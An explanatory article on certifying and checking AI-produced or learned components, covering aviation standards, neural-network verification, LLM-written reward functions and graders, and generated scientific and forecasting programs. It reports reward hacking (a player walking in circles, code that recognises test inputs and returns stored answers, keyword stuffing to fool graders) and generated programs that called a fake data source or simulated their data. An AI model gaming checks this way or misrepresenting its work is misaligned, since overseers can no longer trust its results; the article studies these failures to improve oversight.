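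The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not ban AI, although people sometimes cite the standard as if it did. Its entry for "artificial intelligence – fault correction" is neutral at SIL 1 and "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4. The entry is about using AI to predict and correct a system's faults. It doesn't cover every learned component, and it doesn't cover code that an AI model wrote before the system went into service. A developer can also use a technique that the standard doesn't recommend if the safety assessor accepts the reasons for using it. The entry shows caution about AI, but it gives an assessor little help in judging a modern neural network.

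### A separate route for learned components

EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, is building a second route to certification for neural networks rather than insisting that they be readable. The route is based on learning assurance, which EASA's 2024 concept paper defines as planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The component must also meet its requirements, cope with disturbances and perform well on data it has not seen.

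Much of the checking therefore moves from the code to the data. Developers must show that their data are correct and represent the conditions in which the aircraft will operate. They test the trained model on independent data and calculate a limit on how much worse it might perform in service. They must also show that the model didn't change when they moved it from the training computers to the much smaller ones on the aircraft.

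EASA also asks for explanations, in as much detail as engineers, investigators and pilots each need. It accepts that fully explaining how a network works may be impossible. In that case, the developer can add a monitor that checks the network's output and hands over to a conventional backup system. This monitor is similar to the braking monitor for a self-driving car.

EASA will not initially accept learned components in the most critical software. It will limit them to levels C and D because it has little experience with them and lacks ways to show that they meet the hardest objectives. Aviation's usual target for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours, and supporting that with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion failure-free hours.

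The concept paper also partly supports the claim about inspectable logic. EASA says that learned models are harder to verify than rule-based software because they are opaque, and that some applicants are returning to knowledge-based AI because of high safety standards. These applicants chose readable methods because such methods were easier to certify, although no rule required them.

None of the new documents was final in late 2026, apart from the 2024 concept paper, which is guidance:

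| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Learned systems that assist people or act under their oversight | Published in March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operation without a person present | Draft released in June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | Detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness | Published on 10 November 2025; still a proposal in September 2026 |
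| ARP6983/ED-324, from SAE and EUROCAE | How to develop learned components up to level C | Draft in October 2026; due on 31 December |

EASA wrote the 2025 proposal in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first of two stages, but EASA (2026) included only this first proposal in its September account to Asia-Pacific regulators. The draft third issue of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) calls the last in its current plan, could matter for transparent programs and models because it adds symbolic AI. EASA has said it isn't targeting rule-based algorithms that already have approval. Whether a rule set written by a large model counts as ordinary software or symbolic AI may depend on where EASA draws the boundary between the two.

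The joint standard has also been delayed. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE planned to publish it in June 2026 and were still working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now gives the end of December as the target. The first version covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. A report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

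The FAA has started from individual applications instead. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing a conventional algorithm that needed a lot of computing power. Collins supplied evidence about the network's design, training data and test results. The precedent is cautious, because the function is at level D and the pilot can ignore the advice, but it shows that a regulator will accept logic that nobody can read when the stakes are low. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the joint standard concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished model.

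### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, a version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the best-known example of the difference between reading a system and verifying it. It uses inputs such as another aircraft's distance and direction and both aircraft's speeds to choose between "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

Its designers modelled how two aircraft might move and had a computer score each piece of advice in each situation. The scores filled a lookup table of about two gigabytes, which is a lot for a small aircraft's computer. Researchers then trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table, and together these take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 weights and biases.

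Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford showed in 2017 that software could prove statements about these networks. One such statement is that the network never answers "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. A proof covers all of these situations, whereas testing could only sample them.

The method relies on each neuron outputting its total if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Once the software assumes which case applies to each neuron, the network becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities, and standard methods can determine whether any input breaks the property. With 300 neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰ ways to assign the cases, far too many to try. The software of Katz and colleagues avoids most of them by considering a neuron's two cases separately only when it has to. For some properties it found a counterexample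 instead of a proof, so engineers know which situation to fix.

Nobody learned to read the networks in the process. The original table wasn't readable in practice either, since a person could look up any of its hundreds of millions of numbers but could not check them all. For these properties, a proof about an opaque network is much stronger evidence than a careful reading of the table would be.

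Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, but a network could satisfy all ten and still give bad advice in a situation that none of them covers. Such proofs get much harder as networks grow, and a property such as "recognises every pedestrian" is difficult to state in terms of pixels. A proof may also treat numbers as exact, while an aircraft's computer rounds them, so engineers would have to show that rounding can't change the advice.

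### When a large model wrote the code

DO-178C covers the finished software and the evidence for it, so a company could in principle submit code from a large model. But at level A, 30 of the 71 objectives require a check by someone other than the author. The standard dates from 2011 and was written with human authors and reviewers in mind. If one copy of a model writes the code and another reviews it, both will probably miss the same kinds of errors because their weights are identical. A human reviewer, or at least a very different model, would better serve the purpose of the rule.

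The company must also decide whether to qualify the large model as a tool, under a companion standard called DO-330. It has to do this if the tool replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies the output. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, sets out the levels of qualification, of which TQL-1 is the strictest:

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
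| Put an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, while replacing other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A large model that writes level A code belongs in the top left corner of the table. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* explains that DO-330 is based on DO-178, so the company would have to produce evidence about the model similar to what DO-178 requires for the code. This looks infeasible, because nobody can trace a large model's weights to requirements. But EASA's September 2026 account says that tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. A company can therefore use a large model to write the code if it still has the code verified this way. It saves on programming but still has to pay for verification, which is often expensive.

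Written requirements are harder to supply. A search kept the evolved pendulum program because it scored well in a simulator, and the 0.9 by which it multiplies the speed doesn't come from any requirement. An engineer could add one afterwards, such as "the motor command shall be 5 times the lean minus 0.9 times the speed." Every line would then trace to a requirement, but that requirement would only repeat the code, so the tracing would be as uninformative as the neural network's perfect coverage. A useful requirement would specify the result the numbers must achieve, for example that the pendulum returns upright within two seconds from any lean of up to 20 degrees. Engineers could then test whether 0.9 meets this requirement, and replace it if it doesn't.

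A similar problem arises if the large model also writes the tests. Hayhurst and colleagues quote guidance against writing tests from the code, because testers tend to assume that whatever the code does is correct. A model that had read the faulty spoiler code could easily write a test that passes only if the spoilers extend on take-off. The model that writes the tests should therefore see only the requirements.

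Proofs could reduce the amount of generated code that people have to check by hand. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows developers to complement testing with mathematical proof. For the spoilers, an engineer might state one property:

```
for all inputs: if extend is true, then idle is true
```

A large model could write both the program and the proof, and a separate proof checker would accept the proof only if every step followed, so the model wouldn't have to be reliable. No valid proof exists for the version without brackets, and a search for one would turn up the take-off run as a counterexample. If the company used the checker in place of other checks, it would have to qualify the checker. For level A software, that means meeting TQL-4, which is less strict than the TQL-1 required for a code generator whose output isn't checked. A proof checker can also be small enough for people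 to inspect.

People still have to read the property and decide whether it is the right one. This one is true of the correct program, but also of a program that never extends the spoilers. The engineer would need a second property specifying when the spoilers must extend.

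## Reward functions and graders written as code

A robot in training can also satisfy its reward function without doing what its engineers wanted. The reward function is the formula or program they write to score the robot's behaviour during reinforcement learning. Training strengthens any behaviour that scores well, whether or not the engineers intended it.

Reward functions are natural candidates for readable code. They can be short because they only define what counts as success, and the policy learns how to achieve it during training. They usually run in a simulator that tracks every object's position, so they don't have to interpret images. They are also worth reading carefully, since one wrong line affects every policy trained with it. But people find them hard to write. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners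 said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal.

### Eureka

Eureka was an early system that handed this job to a language model, GPT-4. It works in rounds:

1. The software prompts GPT-4 with a description of the task and the simulator's source code, leaving out any existing reward function.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions. Each one reports its parts separately, such as a bonus for closeness and a penalty for spinning too fast.
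3. The software trains a policy on each function and scores the policies with a measure of success that people wrote.
4. The best function goes into the next prompt, with a record of how each of its parts changed during training, and GPT-4 writes 16 more.

Eureka could try 400 reward functions for each task, over five runs of five rounds each. Ma and colleagues tested it on 29 tasks with 10 kinds of simulated robot, and report that it outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, since Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in another, or 24 of 29 in total. Eureka also selected its rewards using the same measure of success that decided the comparison, while the experts' rewards came ready-made with the benchmarks. On the other hand, the training settings had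 been tuned to suit the experts' rewards.

One published example is a reward for turning an object in a robot hand. This is the first version, with simpler names:

```
rotation = exp(-20 * misalignment)
total = rotation + distance_to_nearest_fingertip
```

The second line adds the distance between the fingers and the object, so the hand scores more by keeping its fingers away. A later version replaces the distance with exp(−10 × distance), which is highest when a finger touches the object. Ma and colleagues label this only as a change of functional form, but anyone reading the first version could have seen that the distance term was backwards.

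A subtler error remained in the formula for misalignment. The simulator stores an orientation as four numbers, and reversing all four signs gives the same orientation. The formula doesn't account for this, so it can score a perfectly aligned object as completely wrong. A search that keeps whatever trains well won't necessarily fix such a mistake, but a roboticist reading the formula might.

### RF-Agent and MLREF

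Eureka builds each round on the best function from the round before. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every function in a tree, along with its training results. The software picks a branch that has scored well or been explored little. A language model then changes the function's structure, adjusts its numbers, borrows parts from other good functions, reasons from the branch's history or tries something different.

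*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores parts of reward functions instead of whole functions. Each part has a name and a written description, and a reward is a weighted sum of parts. The weights depend on the language model's judgment and on how closely each part's score tracked success during training. If a round goes badly, the software returns to the previous set of parts. Dividing the reward into parts should also help readers, who can compare each part with its description, much as they can study a GAM one curve at a time.

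Both papers report large gains on seven tasks from the same benchmark. A score of 0 means doing no better than training on the success measure alone, and 1 means doing as well as training on the expert's reward. One task, opening a cabinet, has an outsized effect on the averages, so the last column gives averages without it, calculated from the published scores.

| Experiment | Method | Average of seven tasks | Without the cabinet |
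|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, using GPT-4o | Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| Liu and colleagues, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Eureka | 2.14 | 1.64 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.63 | 1.49 |
| | MLREF | 3.29 | 1.56 |

On the cabinet task, the expert's reward scored only 0.11, compared with 0.04 for the bare measure. The calculation divides each method's gain over the bare measure by the expert's gain, which is only 0.07 here, so RF-Agent's score of 0.79 counts as nearly 11 times the expert's gain. Without this task, Eureka comes first in Liu and colleagues' experiment, so MLREF's 25% lead over RF-Agent depends on it. On ten tasks for two-handed robots, MLREF averaged 0.71, compared with 0.66 for Eureka and 0.65 for RF-Agent, but it was best on only two of them.

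The choice of language model may matter more than the search method. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, Eureka's average rose from 0.63 with GPT-4o-mini to 2.00 with GPT-4o. All of these methods take a lot of compute, because each one trains dozens or hundreds of policies to find one good reward.

All three also need a measure of success to guide their search. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, consider this Eureka's main limitation and have language models write the measure as well. This saves labour, but the measure determines which rewards the search keeps, so a reviewer should read it before any of the rewards.

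### A loophole in five lines

Suppose a robot has to push a block to a target. This illustrative reward compares the block's distance from the target, in centimetres, before and after each step:

```
def reward(before, after):
    r = 0
    if after < before: r += 1     # the block moved closer
    if after < 1: r += 10         # the block arrived, and the episode ends
    return r
```

The third line adds points for moving the block closer to the target, but no line subtracts points for moving it away. A robot that pushes the block straight to the target in 10 steps earns 20 points, while one that slides it back and forth for 200 steps moves it closer 100 times and earns 100 points. A reviewer can find this loophole in the code by looking for a way to earn the same points twice.

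The repair is to pay for the change in distance:

```
def reward(before, after):
    r = before - after            # moving away costs what moving closer earned
    if after < 1: r += 10
    return r
```

Sliding the block back and forth now earns nothing. Pushing it 30 centimetres to the target earns about 30 points for progress and 10 for arriving.

### Potential-based shaping

The repaired reward is close to a general method. Rewarding only success makes learning slow, because a robot may try thousands of times before it succeeds once. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. A step from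 s to s′ then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole episode, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with the matching term in the second, the Φ(s₂) terms cancel in the same way, and so on. Over an episode of T steps, only −Φ(s₀) + γᵀΦ(s_T) remains. If the potential of every final state is zero, this equals −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot starts. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best policy doesn't change.

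In the block example, γ is 1 and the potential is minus the distance, so F is `before - after`. But the repaired code breaks the rule about final states when time runs out before the block arrives. Suppose the block starts 30 centimetres from the target. One policy always leaves it 3 centimetres short. Another gets it to the target half the time and otherwise knocks it to 60 centimetres from the target. Only the second policy succeeds at all, but the code gives the first 27 points and the second an average of 5.

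To follow the rule, the code has to reward the robot for any distance left when time runs out. The averages are then 30 and 35, so the second policy scores higher. The extra line looks like a mistake because it rewards a robot for failing, and a reviewer who doesn't know the theorem might well delete it.

The potential doesn't have to be right. In a three-state example in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), the potentials were deliberately misleading and 10 to 20 times as large as the real reward, yet the best policy didn't change. An opaque model can therefore safely supply the potentials, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) proposes using a vision-language model for this. To know which policy is best, people only have to read the original reward and check that the code applies the formula correctly.

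The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy, and a misleading potential can make it harder to find. It also doesn't correct a wrong goal, since the best policy under a badly written reward stays the best. The guarantee can also weaken in practice. *TACO* (2026) applies the formula when training AI agents to use tools, but treats the theorem as an argument for the design rather than a guarantee, partly because the training method rescales rewards.

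Language models don't usually write rewards in this form unless someone requires it. Eureka's reward function for turning an object, for example, gives credit at every step for closeness to the target. Ng and colleagues showed that any other form of added reward can change the best policy in some environment, so reviewers have to check such rewards case by case.

### How generated rewards fail

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied rewards that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for simple grid games. They found two common types of failure and a rarer third, though they don't give counts:

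| Failure | Frequency | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Reward flooding | Common | Small payments at every step add up to more than the reward for success |
| Misunderstanding the game | Common | The code misreads an action or uses information that the game doesn't provide |
| Weak shaping | Rare | The bonuses are too small to guide learning |

One example of flooding is a generated reward function for a task where the player has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The function gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key while the door was shut, so 25 of those steps gave as much reward as opening the door. In a short trial, the player trained on this function succeeded 29% of the time. Over three revisions, Haiku removed the per-step reward and made other changes, and the final player succeeded 99% of the time. A reviewer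 can check for flooding by multiplying each per-step reward by the episode length and comparing the result with the reward for success.

Misunderstandings depend heavily on the documentation. Some reward functions treated the codes for turning left and right as directions of travel. When Wang and colleagues supplied a complete description of the game, automated checks found no accepted function that used invalid actions or undocumented information.

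These are the average success rates on four of the nine grid games:

| Game | Reward for success only | Haiku's first attempt | After up to three revisions | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal | 2% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
| Key in a corridor of rooms | 12% | 31% | 87% | 29% |
| Gap in a wall of lava | 64% | 38% | 54% | 63% |
| Four rooms | 27% | 20% | 23% | 18% |

On the last two games, the generated rewards did worse than no shaping. The 58% average for the first game combines some first attempts that worked almost perfectly with others that failed almost completely. Repeating the training with the same reward function changed the result very little. Better models and documentation help. With the complete description, Claude Opus 5's first attempts averaged 91% on the first game and 84% on the second.

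Wang and colleagues also tried to detect flooding automatically with a check that flagged any policy that earned a high reward but rarely succeeded, but the check was unreliable. When they removed it in a small test on the corridor game, average success rose from 71% to 100%. In simulated running tasks, where nothing counted as success, the check flagged a problem in every round and led the model to delete useful parts of the reward.

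### Reading the reward is not reading the policy

A person who has read a reward function knows what training will reward, but not what the trained policy will do. The policy is usually a neural network, and it may earn the reward in ways no reader foresaw. If a large model instead writes the controller as code, people can read the program that chooses the actions.

Another of the rewards in Wang and colleagues' study gave the player 0.02 points for every step forward. The game itself gives at most 1 point for reaching the goal, and 50 steps in any direction earn as much. The player learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. The bonus looks harmless in the code because a player has to walk to reach the key, the door and the goal. A careful reader could have worked out that it was too large, but would have had to watch the player to know how it would respond.

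Some problems don't show up in the code. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write readable rewards that did about as well as experts' rewards, or better, on 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks. It also used GPT-4 to teach a simulated four-legged robot to lie down, but the robot learned to do so upside down. The reward was consistent with the instruction, which hadn't specified which side should face up. A user who had seen only a video and a learning curve pointed out the problem in one sentence, and a rewritten reward fixed it.

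A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. If the target is always on the left side of the table during training, a network that has learned to push blocks left, rather than to the target, will earn full reward. Testers can't detect this by reading the reward code, and will only discover it if they move the target.

Reading a reward function's code can catch errors with little effort before an expensive training run, but the trained policy still needs as much testing as one trained on a reward function that people can't read.

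### Programs that grade text

Developers also score text to compare language models and to train them. They often use another large model as the judge, which costs money for every answer and can be hard to reproduce. The best evidence on replacing such a judge with a program comes from grading search results, which is simpler than grading a chatbot's replies.

In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) tested a method they call ExecJudges on seven collections from TREC, a series of search-engine evaluations. Trained assessors at NIST, the US standards institute, had already graded how relevant each text was to a search topic. For each topic, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote three programs independently, using the assessors' guidelines and some graded examples from other topics.

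For the query "when was the salvation army founded", each of the three programs checks whether a passage is about the Salvation Army, whether it contains some answer, whether the answer is exact and whether the passage is mainly about the question. A fixed formula outside the generated code turns these results into a grade from 0 to 3. The final grade is the average of the three grades, rounded down, because individual programs tended to grade too generously.

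One of these programs searches for the years 1865 and 1878. Opus wrote its own knowledge of the answer into the code, where anyone can check it.

The table shows agreement with NIST's assessors on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge graded up to 100 passages per call. In the last two columns, both methods also had 16 of the assessors' grades for each topic.

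| Collection | Programs | Sonnet 5.5 | Programs, 16 grades | Sonnet 5.5, 16 grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Learning 2019 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Deep Learning 2020 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Deep Learning 2021 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Deep Learning 2022 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Deep Learning 2023 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Robust04 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
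| TREC-COVID | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Without the assessors' grades, the programs beat or roughly matched Sonnet on the first four collections and fell behind on the last three. The researchers developed the method on the 2019 and 2020 collections and changed it after a pilot on 2021. On the four collections they held back, the programs were level with this judge on 2022 and behind on the other three. A second Sonnet judge, which graded one passage per call, also beat them on 2022.

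The 16 grades per topic help the programs a lot, but the researchers chose them to cover every level of relevance, which requires knowing the grades in advance. In a more realistic test on the first three collections, they supplied grades for the three passages that best matched the query's words, and agreement barely changed.

Writing the programs cost $0.17 to $0.49 per topic, and grading with them was then free. Sonnet's cost grows with the number of texts, so the programs become cheaper than Sonnet at about 200 to 350 texts per topic. Without the assessors' grades, the programs were cheaper in these experiments only on Robust04 and TREC-COVID, the two collections where they trailed Sonnet most.

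The programs' mistakes are easy to trace. For a query about cold bridging (heat escaping through gaps in insulation), one passage begins, "Think of anything in your wall that's not insulation as a bridge." An assessor and Sonnet both gave it a 2, but all three programs gave it a 0 because they searched for phrases like "cold bridge" or "thermal bridge".

Anyone can read these programs, but the 2019 collection alone needed 120 of them, with a median length of 74 lines, or nearly 9,000 lines in total. Agichtein and colleagues didn't measure how well people could check them. They also tried a single program for all topics, but its agreement with the assessors was close to chance. So a large model can write code that judges answers on one topic, such as the Salvation Army, but can't yet write code that judges relevance in general.

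### Which qualities a program can grade

*ExecRubrics* (2026) applies the same idea to long answers, including answers to health questions. A large model turns a written list of criteria into a scoring program, and the program's scores reproduce a substantial part of people's preferences between answers. The programs still need better ways to pick out the individual claims in an answer, and they work better in some fields than in others.

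How well a program can grade an answer depends on whether the quality leaves a trace that code can measure:

| Quality | What a program can check | What can fool it |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The reply is valid JSON and under 200 words | Very little |
| Presence of an answer | A sentence contains "Salvation Army", "founded" and "1865" | "The Salvation Army was not founded in 1865" |
| Working code | The code passes a set of tests | Code that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers |

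These weaknesses matter more if developers use the grader as a reward, as Agichtein and colleagues suggest for future work. Most web pages weren't written to fool a grading program, but training a language model on the grader's scores would reinforce any trick that raised them. The model might learn to add a sentence with the right keywords to every reply, just as the player in the grid game learned to walk in circles. The researchers didn't test whether this happens.

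Tact and harm are much harder to grade with code because they depend on who is reading and why. "At least it was quick" may comfort one grieving person and hurt another. A warning about which cleaning products produce poisonous gas is useful to a parent, but dangerous to give to someone who has just said they want to hurt a flatmate. A program could search for that threat, but people can phrase it in countless ways, as with the veiled harassment that no moderation rule could capture.

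A program can check some aspects of honesty. If an AI agent reports that it ran the tests and they all passed, a program can compare the report with a log of what the agent did. A program can't check honesty this way when every sentence of a reply is accurate but the reply leaves out a fact that would have changed the reader's mind.

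## Scientific models used in safety decisions

Physical quantities are much easier to handle in code than tact or honesty, and many safety decisions already depend on equations that people can read. The kidneys remove many drugs from the body, for example, so doctors give lower doses to patients whose kidneys work poorly. To estimate how well they work, doctors often use the Cockcroft–Gault formula from 1976:

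```
clearance = (140 - age) * weight / (72 * creatinine)     # 15% lower for women
```

The result is roughly how many millilitres of blood plasma the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute. For a 70-year-old man who weighs 72 kilograms and has 1 milligram of creatinine per decilitre, the result is 70.

A reader can check the units. The formula takes weight in kilograms, so a program that uses the same man's weight in pounds, 159, gets 155 instead of 70, and he could receive about twice the right dose.

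A doctor can also see the formula's limits by reading it. Creatinine comes from muscle and is in the denominator, so the formula overestimates kidney function in frail patients with little muscle. It also has no input for whether creatinine is still rising. When kidneys fail suddenly, creatinine takes a day or more to build up, and until then the formula's estimate is too high. A neural network with the same inputs would share this second weakness, and a doctor could see that from its list of inputs, but could learn how the network handles frail patients only by testing it.

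A person or program still has to find the inputs in the patient's notes. Kumar and colleagues' generated patterns extract age and weight fairly reliably, and a reader can check whether the patterns confuse pounds with kilograms. *Development of an LLM Pipeline Exceeding Physician-documented Cardiovascular Risk Scores* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a large model to extract the values and fixed code to do the arithmetic, because large models can miscalculate. That system is partly transparent, since a doctor can check the arithmetic once for all patients but has to check the extracted values for each patient.

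### Outside the range of the data

Engineers often need predictions for conditions more extreme than any in their data. The pressure of wind on a wall, in newtons per square metre, is about 0.613v², where v is the wind speed in metres per second. A neural network might learn this relationship from records that stop at 30 metres per second. If its neurons work like those in the ACAS Xu networks, its predictions eventually follow a straight line as the wind gets stronger. A line that continues the curve's slope at 30 gives a pressure of 1,655 at 60 metres per second, while the formula gives 2,207. A builder who relied on this prediction would design for 25% too little pressure. Tests on held-out records wouldn't reveal the error, because those records also stop at 30.

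The formula works at 60 metres per second because pressure rises with the square of the speed. A wrong formula can predict less accurately than the network. For example, adding the term (v/40)²⁰ changes the prediction by less than 0.01 at 30 metres per second, so it would hardly affect the fit, but it adds 3,325 at 60. An engineer who read that formula would delete the extra term immediately.

### Equations that a model can't recall

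A large model can write down the wind formula from memory, so success on textbook laws is weak evidence that it can find new ones. *LLM-SRBench* (2025) is a set of 239 problems designed to prevent models from relying on memory. For 111 of them, the designers solved a known law for a different variable, such as the wind speed that produces a given pressure. The other 128 combine familiar scientific terms with invented but plausible ones, so no textbook contains the whole equation. The best system in 2025 recovered only 31% of the equations.

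*Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports newer results on the benchmark's biology problems. All the methods below, including the paper's new method, IGSR, use a large model to help search for equations. Always guessing the average would give an error of 1.

| Method | Typical error inside the data's range | Typical error outside it | Equations recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGSR | Below 0.000001 | 0.00004 | 17% |
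| ICSR | 0.001 | 4.6 | 0% |
| LaSR | 0.017 | 6.8 | 0% |
| LLM-SR | 0.29 | 139 | 2% |

ICSR's equations appeared very accurate inside the range but predicted very poorly outside it. IGSR did far better, but its accuracy outside the range was still only 64%, with a tolerance of 10%. It also recovered far fewer equations than it fitted well, so a readable formula that predicts accurately may still be the wrong law. The comparison doesn't include a neural network trained on the same data, so it can't show which kind of model extrapolates better. Current large models are much better at mathematics than those of 2025 and might recover more equations.

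Knowing what the data represent can help a language model find an accurate formula. In *Foundation models for equation discovery in high energy physics* (2025), a language model was told in its prompt that the data described the angles at which particles emerge. Its formula was more accurate outside the range of the data than one from PySR, a standard equation-search program that lacked this information. But physicists already know the true equation, so the language model may have remembered some of it.

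Google Research (2026) used a system that wrote programs to explain how a simulated zebrafish responds to moving stripes. When the system had the fish's wiring diagram, its programs recovered the real mechanism and worked on new patterns. Without the diagram, it found statistical shortcuts.

Analysts can also estimate when to distrust a formula. They usually set error margins from its mistakes on held-out data, but these margins are often too narrow outside the range of the data used to fit it. *Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (2026) describes a method that keeps many equations that fit about equally well, like the models in a Rashomon set, and widens the margin where they disagree. On 109 problems, a measure of how well the margins achieved their intended coverage outside that range rose from 0.58 to 0.83.

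### Forecasting COVID-19 admissions

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions from many research teams and combines them into an ensemble. *CFA's Insights for Respiratory Virus Season*, from CDC, explains that the combined forecasts help officials make public health decisions.

A large model could make such forecasts directly, but *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) finds no firm evidence that large models predict the next values in a series of numbers more accurately than specialised forecasting models. In one experiment it cites, removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it.

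Google had a large model write the forecasting programs instead. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, called ERA, which works much like AlphaEvolve, the agent that produced Google's scheduling rule. In each search for a COVID-19 forecasting program, ERA tried 2,000 versions.

The programs had to forecast admissions in 52 US states and territories for the current week and the next three. Lower scores are better, and forecasts score well when their ranges are narrow but contain the true number. For example, an 80% range from 100 to 140 admissions adds 40 points for its width. If the true number is 150, each of the 10 admissions above the range adds another 10 points, for a total of 140 points. The final score is a weighted average over several ranges and a central forecast.

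For the 2024/25 season, ERA scored 25.9 and the CDC ensemble 29.1, an apparent improvement of 11%. However, ERA had an unfair advantage. Hospitals report some admissions late, so the latest figures often change afterwards. ERA's programs used the corrected figures, while the CDC's teams had to use the first reports. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, grouped the forecasts by how much the latest figure later changed:

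| Later change in the latest figure | Share of forecasts | ERA's score divided by the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

Where the figures barely changed, ERA was no better than the ensemble. Nine of the 1,430 state-week combinations account for a fifth of ERA's advantage over the ensemble. Matching the ensemble is still impressive. The problem was in the data, so nobody could have found it by reading the forecasting programs.

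Google then submitted forecasts in real time during the 2025/26 season, without access to later corrections. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the forecasts consistently matched or beat the CDC's ensembles for flu, COVID-19 and RSV, another respiratory virus. *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026) reports that Google had the best average accuracy over the season for all three. Bracher and Funk also find the real-time results convincing. These results are much better evidence than the original 11%, but the new version combines many generated programs, so there is more to read.

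### How readable the forecasting programs are

ERA's large model wrote about 3,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each version of a COVID-19 program, which is probably around 300 lines. A person could read that in an afternoon, but how much they would learn varies a lot between programs. One of the simplest copies a model from the University of Massachusetts. In outline, it works like this:

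```
root = c + a1*last_week**0.25 + a2*two_weeks_ago**0.25 + ... + a6*six_weeks_ago**0.25
forecast = root ** 4
```

All the states share the same coefficients, and each state has one more number for its uncertainty. A reader can check all of this, and might notice that if `root` fell below zero, raising it to the fourth power would give a positive number of admissions.

Many of the other programs train boosted trees or neural networks. Their code shows which inputs they use and how training works, but the decision logic is in the trained model, so these programs aren't transparent artifacts even when their code is clear.

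In a separate three-week test, 14 of ERA's programs beat the CDC ensemble. The best one combined averages from the same time of year in earlier years with a renewal equation, which comes from epidemic theory:

new infections = R × recent infections, weighted by how infectious each person is now

R is the number of people each infected person goes on to infect. If R stays at 1.2 and each round of infection takes five days, infections slightly more than double in three weeks. If schools are about to close, an official can see this assumption and question it. The program scored 11.6, compared with 12.9 for the ensemble and 14.4 for the ERA model that had come first over the whole season. This suggests readable methods can compete here, but three weeks is a short test, and Aygün and colleagues again used data from after the forecast dates.

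Experts who read the programs also found problems that the scores hadn't revealed. One program was meant to use genetic and wastewater data but called a fake data source instead. Another simulated the behavioural data it was supposed to use. Aygün and colleagues still counted both programs as following their instructions, but a health official who knew only the programs' descriptions would badly misjudge what the forecasts relied on. Martinson and colleagues later used an automated judge to check whether programs follow the scientific theory they are supposed to implement.

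### Where nobody knows a compact law

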